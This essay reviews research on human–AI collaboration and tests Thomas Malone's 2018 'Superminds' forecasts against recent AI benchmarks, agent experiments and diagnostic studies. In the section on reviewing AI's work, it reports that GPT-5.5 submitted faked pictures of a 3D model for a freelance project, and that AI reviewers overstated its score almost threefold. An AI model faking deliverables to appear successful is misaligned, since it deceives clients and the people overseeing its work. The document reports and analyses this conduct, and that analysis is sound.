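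Vaccaro and colleagues think that a better division of labour, in which the AI does only the parts it is clearly better at, might have produced synergy. In more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three of the experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average effect was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the idea remains a hypothesis. It fits Malone's claim in the book that people and computers will achieve gains only "when they are connected in the right ways". But almost any disappointing average is compatible with that qualification, so a test of the claim has to specify the right ways beforehand.

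The study has other limitations. It excludes tasks that people or AI can do only with the other's help, which may be where the combination is most useful. Average accuracy also barely reflects rare but very serious mistakes, and people may be worth including if they catch some of those. The tasks researchers chose may differ from those people use AI for at work. The synergy results showed no sign of publication bias, but the augmentation results showed some, so the 0.64 may be too high. The results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

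### When advice hurts

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), a group led from MIT, try to work out when advice from an AI helps and when it does harm. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, they express the effect as the value of what the AI adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using the advice badly. They concentrate on correlation neglect, the mistake of treating the AI's evidence as new when it partly repeats one's own.

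Suppose a patient is as likely as not to have a disease. A doctor has a test result that triples the odds of the disease, and has noticed something at the bedside that divides them by four. The odds are then 3 to 4, so the patient probably doesn't have the disease. An AI that has seen only the test result reports odds of 3 to 1 in favour. If the doctor treats this report as independent evidence, she counts the test result twice and gets odds of 9 to 4. She then changes a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, even though the AI's advice was accurate.

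*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) derives exact boundaries for when an AI helps a person and when the two together do better than either alone. These depend on how informative the AI is compared with the person, how much of its evidence the person already has, and how much the person trusts it. One example is a person who is right 76 percent of the time, trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap in their evidence. If the person already has 90 percent of the AI's evidence, the paper's formulas imply that the combination is best only when the AI's accuracy is between about 74 and 77 percent. A less accurate AI makes the person worse, and a more accurate one would do better alone. If the overlap is 50 percent, any AI helps, and the combination is best until the AI's accuracy reaches about 82 percent.

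This suggests training AI to supply what people lack. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes another use. When a radiologist is likely to take an AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis, the software could show how uncertain the AI is.

In the data that Kong and colleagues analysed, however, people's main mistake was to give the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The 315 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI, and their accuracy rose from 61 to 82 percent. The overlap was only about a tenth. With OpenAI's GPT-4o they reached 85 percent, but GPT-4o alone reached 88. With the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, they did about as well as the AI alone. The experiment supports the prediction that a strong enough AI will beat the combination, but it contains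 no case in which advice made people worse.

### Keeping judgments independent

Mixed groups do much better when nobody has to decide whether to believe the AI. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written medical cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform that Malone had featured in his 2018 slides. Physicians had already given 40,762 diagnoses, each a single answer or a ranked list. The researchers asked five language models for ranked lists and combined these with the physicians' diagnoses by formula. The formula gave a first choice a full point, a second choice half a point and so on, with more weight for more accurate sources.

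Four of the five models outperformed the average physician, and all five together outperformed 85 percent of physicians. Adding a single physician still improved every model's results. The models failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician did list it in 30 to 38 percent of those cases. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom gave the same wrong answer. When a question has thousands of possible answers, wrong answers are spread across many options, while correct answers all count toward the same one. Yes-or-no questions lack this advantage because everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

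The researchers combined the groups only in their calculations, and the physicians never worked with the models. The platform may have left out both very rare and very ordinary cases, so Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound for clinics. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the best of them gained least from adding a physician.

Independence can help with simpler decisions too. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a rule in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers simulated this with ten existing datasets of over 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and hotel reviews. The rule beat ordinary AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

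The reason is that people are stubborn. When correct AI advice contradicted their first judgment, they adopted it only 34 percent of the time, whereas an independent second person sided with the AI in 71 percent of such cases. When the AI was wrong, people kept their correct answer 80 percent of the time, while the second person chose correctly only 47 percent of the time. But the AI was right in 77 percent of all cases, so using a second person gained more correct answers than it lost.

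The rule amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI. If each person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the vote is right with probability *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*. Two people who are right 75 percent of the time and an AI that is right 85 percent of the time reach 88 percent together. With people this accurate, the vote beats the AI alone as long as the AI is right less than 90 percent of the time. For people who are right 55 percent of the time, like those who read the hotel reviews, that limit falls to 60 percent, so an AI that is right 73 percent of the time would do better alone. For the bird-watchers, who were right 81 percent of the time, the limit is about 95 percent.

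This explains much of the conflict between the studies. People can improve on an AI that is better than they are if they are reasonably good themselves, make different mistakes and don't have to judge its advice. Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis required people to judge the AI's advice. In the football markets, the traders could see the price, so their judgments weren't fully independent, but the price combined them and no single person made the final decision. Real errors overlap more than the formula assumes, which reduces the gain. Independence also takes more human work. Berger and colleagues' rule required the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

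## How have the book's claims about AI held up since 2018?

How much people can add to a group that includes computers depends on how capable the computers are, and Malone made several forecasts about that when the book came out. He said that even the most advanced programs at the time had only specialized intelligence. He told Guszcza and Schwartz that a five-year-old had more general intelligence than any of those programs, because a child could talk sensibly about far more subjects and cope better with an unpredictable physical environment.

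This was a fair description of 2018. Malone's forecast was bolder. He thought that machines able to do everything people do, better and cheaper, were "probably at least many decades away". He gave a similar estimate for human-level AI in an interview with Baskin, *In ‘Superminds,’ an argument for calm about robots, artificial intelligence, and jobs*, and said the media had made it seem closer than it was. Malone's 2018 slides include a chart by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala that plots past predictions of human-level AI against the years they were made. The poor record of such predictions is a reason to distrust long estimates as well as short ones.

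### General intelligence

In Malone's comparison of AI with a child, the part about conversation failed first. In 2024 he told Asian Management Insights that ChatGPT could hold "intelligent conversations about an amazing range of topics". A program that can do this has more than specialized intelligence in his sense, even if it lacks other abilities.

For longer work, the best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people who set these times are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues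 added much longer tasks to the test in November 2026 and found that models were still improving exponentially on work of this kind.

Those tasks have answers that a computer can check, which helps developers train models by reinforcement learning. This method rewards successful attempts, so it works best where software can recognise success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two other tasks METR tried, which need more judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models came much closer than those of a year before. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

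The results are similar for ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would a colleague's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models averaged 65 percent. Hong (2026) later tested six models, including the successors to those two, on Epoch AI's tasks, and none met the standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. The tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time were 33 times as long in the extrapolations as in OpenAI's data, and 41 times as long as in Google's.

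The Remote Labor Index is the most striking evidence against a wait of many decades, because it tests whole jobs. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI took 240 paid projects from the freelancing site Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of the projects. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), reported 16.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. That score covers only 218 of the projects, but it would still be 14.6 percent if Fable 5 had failed the other 22. Projects that took people longer were not reliably harder for AI, so METR's horizons, which come largely from software, can't be read as a general limit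 on how long a job AI can do.

Progress may also be speeding up because AI now does some of the research on AI. METR spent months studying this inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3), probably mostly because of AI's own contribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Cotra (2026), a forecaster at METR who took no part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

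Malone's estimate now looks much too long for work done at a computer, although "naive" is Cotra's own word and eight years is too short to refute a forecast of many decades. His estimate was also for machines doing everything, including manual work.

### Physical and social skill

Malone named three advantages that people would keep for the foreseeable future: general intelligence, interpersonal skill, and physical skill in complicated and unpredictable places. The tests above all concern work done at a computer, so they don't bear on physical skill. His example was a plumber, who has to open a strange cabinet, clear away the bottles and work around oddly shaped pipes. Because he had already conceded routine assembly-line work to robots, a fair test of this forecast would be a robot working in an unfamiliar house, not in a factory.

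Malone used medicine as his example of interpersonal skill. He expected algorithms to diagnose illness better than most physicians, while people stayed in the room to gather information, help with treatment and offer sympathy. His prediction about diagnosis has largely come true, at least for the written cases that Zöller and colleagues studied. Sympathy is harder to measure than success in negotiation. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Publications* include a June 2026 paper on a large competition between autonomous AI negotiators, but a program that bargains well with another program may still be poor at comforting a patient.

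Malone never claimed that this advantage was permanent. He told Guszcza and Schwartz that he got frustrated with people who said computers would never be creative or have deep interpersonal skills. He also argued that people sometimes prefer a human even when a machine could do better, and this argument will probably hold up longer than one based on what machines can't yet do. People go to the theatre although television has a better picture, and they would rather watch people play football than machines. Patients may likewise want sympathy from a person even if software finds better words.

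### Overestimated AI, underestimated connections

Malone believed that we overestimate AI and underestimate hyperconnectivity. He predicted, in a passage from the book that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, that for the foreseeable future, creating groups of people and computers would be more important than just creating better AI.

The book's claims about AI have aged badly, since even people who expected fast progress have sometimes been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 12-hour estimate was very noisy (interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks that long, but she and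 Malone clearly had very different expectations for the decade ahead.

It is harder to judge whether people underestimated hyperconnectivity, because Malone proposed no way to measure it. His best evidence may be AI, since he told Asian Management Insights that ChatGPT wouldn't have been remotely possible without the vast amount of material people had put on the internet. On this view, the training data for AI, which Malone thought people overrated, was one of the largest products of connecting billions of people. On the question of who should be paid for that data, he and Frank Pasquale have since argued that copyright law was not designed for AI and that training models on people's work calls for a "learnright".

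### Jobs

Malone advised people worried about jobs that "we should probably relax". He told Baskin that past automation had not led to lasting mass unemployment and that AI would probably create more jobs than it destroyed. But he wanted help for displaced workers, including retraining, better job matching and, if necessary, financial support.

Hong and colleagues note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than the number of benchmarks on which it beats people, which gives Malone some support for now. But his remedies are for people who lose a job. If firms adjust by hiring fewer beginners instead of dismissing staff, those remedies wouldn't cover the people affected.

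His reassurance also depends on his other forecasts. Earlier machines left people plenty of work that only they could do, and new jobs developed around that work. The more kinds of work AI can do from start to finish, the less we can learn from the history of automation about what comes next.

### Societies of agents

Malone thought general AI would very likely include something like Minsky's society of mind, in which many specialized forms of reasoning together produce general intelligence. In the excerpt from the book, he offers Watson as a hint of what this might look like. But the large language models that became general are single networks that learn law, chemistry and programming from the same training, and their developers don't assemble them from a specialist in each field.

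The idea of AI as a society has returned, with whole models now working as its members in teams. Giansiracusa (2026) argues in *AI Colonies Are Coming* that the frontier is now what a colony of models can accomplish together.

Working as a team of two agents helped Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index. One agent did the project while the other acted as a demanding client, opening the files, checking them against the brief and sending the work back. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times that of its rivals, so its results can't be credited to teamwork alone. These teams differ somewhat from Minsky's idea. His agents were individually simple, whereas each member of these teams is already a general model, more like a colleague than a part of one mind.

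Agents do much worse when nobody organises them. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied MoltBook, a social network with over two million AI agents that post and comment without human scripts. The researchers count a group as collectively intelligent only if it outperforms its best member working alone, which is close to the stricter test in Malone's 2018 article. To test this, they planted agents that looked like ordinary members and posted tasks at three levels of difficulty, each requiring the ability tested by the level below it.

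| Tier | Task | Posts | Posts with replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 35 | At least one correct comment on 0.19 percent of all questions |
| Information synthesis | School mathematics, with the facts scattered over several comments | 103 | 10 | 11 correct answers in 12 attempts |
| Basic interaction | Read the last number and continue the count | 50 | 15 | 6 correct replies out of 17 |

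Working alone, two of the models that most often power MoltBook's agents did far better on the exam questions: GPT-5.2 answered 7.0 percent correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7 percent. The lack of replies explains most of the difference, but not all of it. On the 35 questions that drew comments, at least one commenter was right on four and the thread as a whole reached the right answer on three, while the two models got five and seven. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, and many only praised the question or expressed interest.

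Li and colleagues also removed the explicit answers from these threads and gave the rest to nine models as background. Three models improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. The largest change was four questions out of 35, so this is weak evidence either way. In the middle tier, which is more informative, agents that tried to combine the scattered facts nearly always succeeded, but 93 of the 103 posts got no reply. Li and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is sparse, shallow interaction rather than the ability of individual agents. Across the whole platform, even popular threads seldom went beyond one round of replies, which supports their conclusion.

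They found no collective intelligence, but the experiment has no human comparison, and a stranger who posted 2,158 exam questions on a human forum might not get many answers either. Malone's account of intelligence suggests the further objection that the agents on MoltBook had no stake in solving these problems, just as someone who colours in an IQ test to make a pretty pattern isn't trying to score well. Li and colleagues point out that the designers of earlier systems such as ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, did give the agents roles and a shared objective, and made them take turns. In Malone's terms, such a team is a hierarchy, while MoltBook was at best a community with very weak norms.

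### People as managers of computers

In 2018 Malone expected people to supply the general intelligence in groups of people and computers. By 2024 he was describing a different role for people. He told Asian Management Insights that however much computers can do, we will probably still want people to set the goals and use human values to judge the results, so people will often be managers of computers. The book's four roles had included the computer as manager. But his view hadn't changed completely. In the same interview he still described computers as good at arithmetic and some kinds of pattern recognition, while "people can do the rest". Since then he has studied narrower questions, such as how far AI is from mastering a given task and which work activities could use it.

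Malone's group has built a tool that divides the work in this way. Supermind Ideator, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, suggests ways to reorganise a company or use a new AI capability, and people judge the suggestions. Malone told Asian Management Insights that his group was using it with Singapore's Changi Airport, where one question was how to get planes ready for their next flight more efficiently.

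Reviewing AI's work is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety tried AI reviewers on the Remote Labor Index, and 新智元 reports that the reviewers overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a reviewer could detect this only by opening the model. People are therefore useful as judges partly because they still judge better than AI, though that advantage may disappear as AI improves. Malone's reason for having people judge, that results should be judged by human values, would still apply.

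### Risk and wisdom

Besides fake news, Malone's examples of what can go wrong include addictive social media feeds and killer robots. In each case, somebody uses the technology for their own ends, such as a company seeking advertising revenue or an army trying to win. The faked pictures are a different problem because no client had asked for them. None of Malone's examples in the interview involves AI departing from its user's goals, although his plan for people to set those goals depends on AI following them.

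Malone told Guszcza and Schwartz that we should want our "global supermind", all the world's people and computers together, to make choices that are wise as well as smart. A smart group achieves its goals, and a wise one also has goals worth achieving. A feed that keeps people scrolling all night is smart because it achieves its owner's goal, but it is unwise by most other standards. Malone advises asking which values we think wisest and shaping our superminds to support them. He has an IQ test for groups but no comparable measure of wisdom, and people who disagree about values will disagree about which groups are wise.

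Malone expects people to want to set the goals, but they may not be able to. A more practical test, drawn from his account of hierarchy, is whether people who delegate a decision can take it back. A passenger who dislikes a self-driving car can take the bus, but a country that had let AI run its ministries for twenty years might have nobody left who knew how to do the work.
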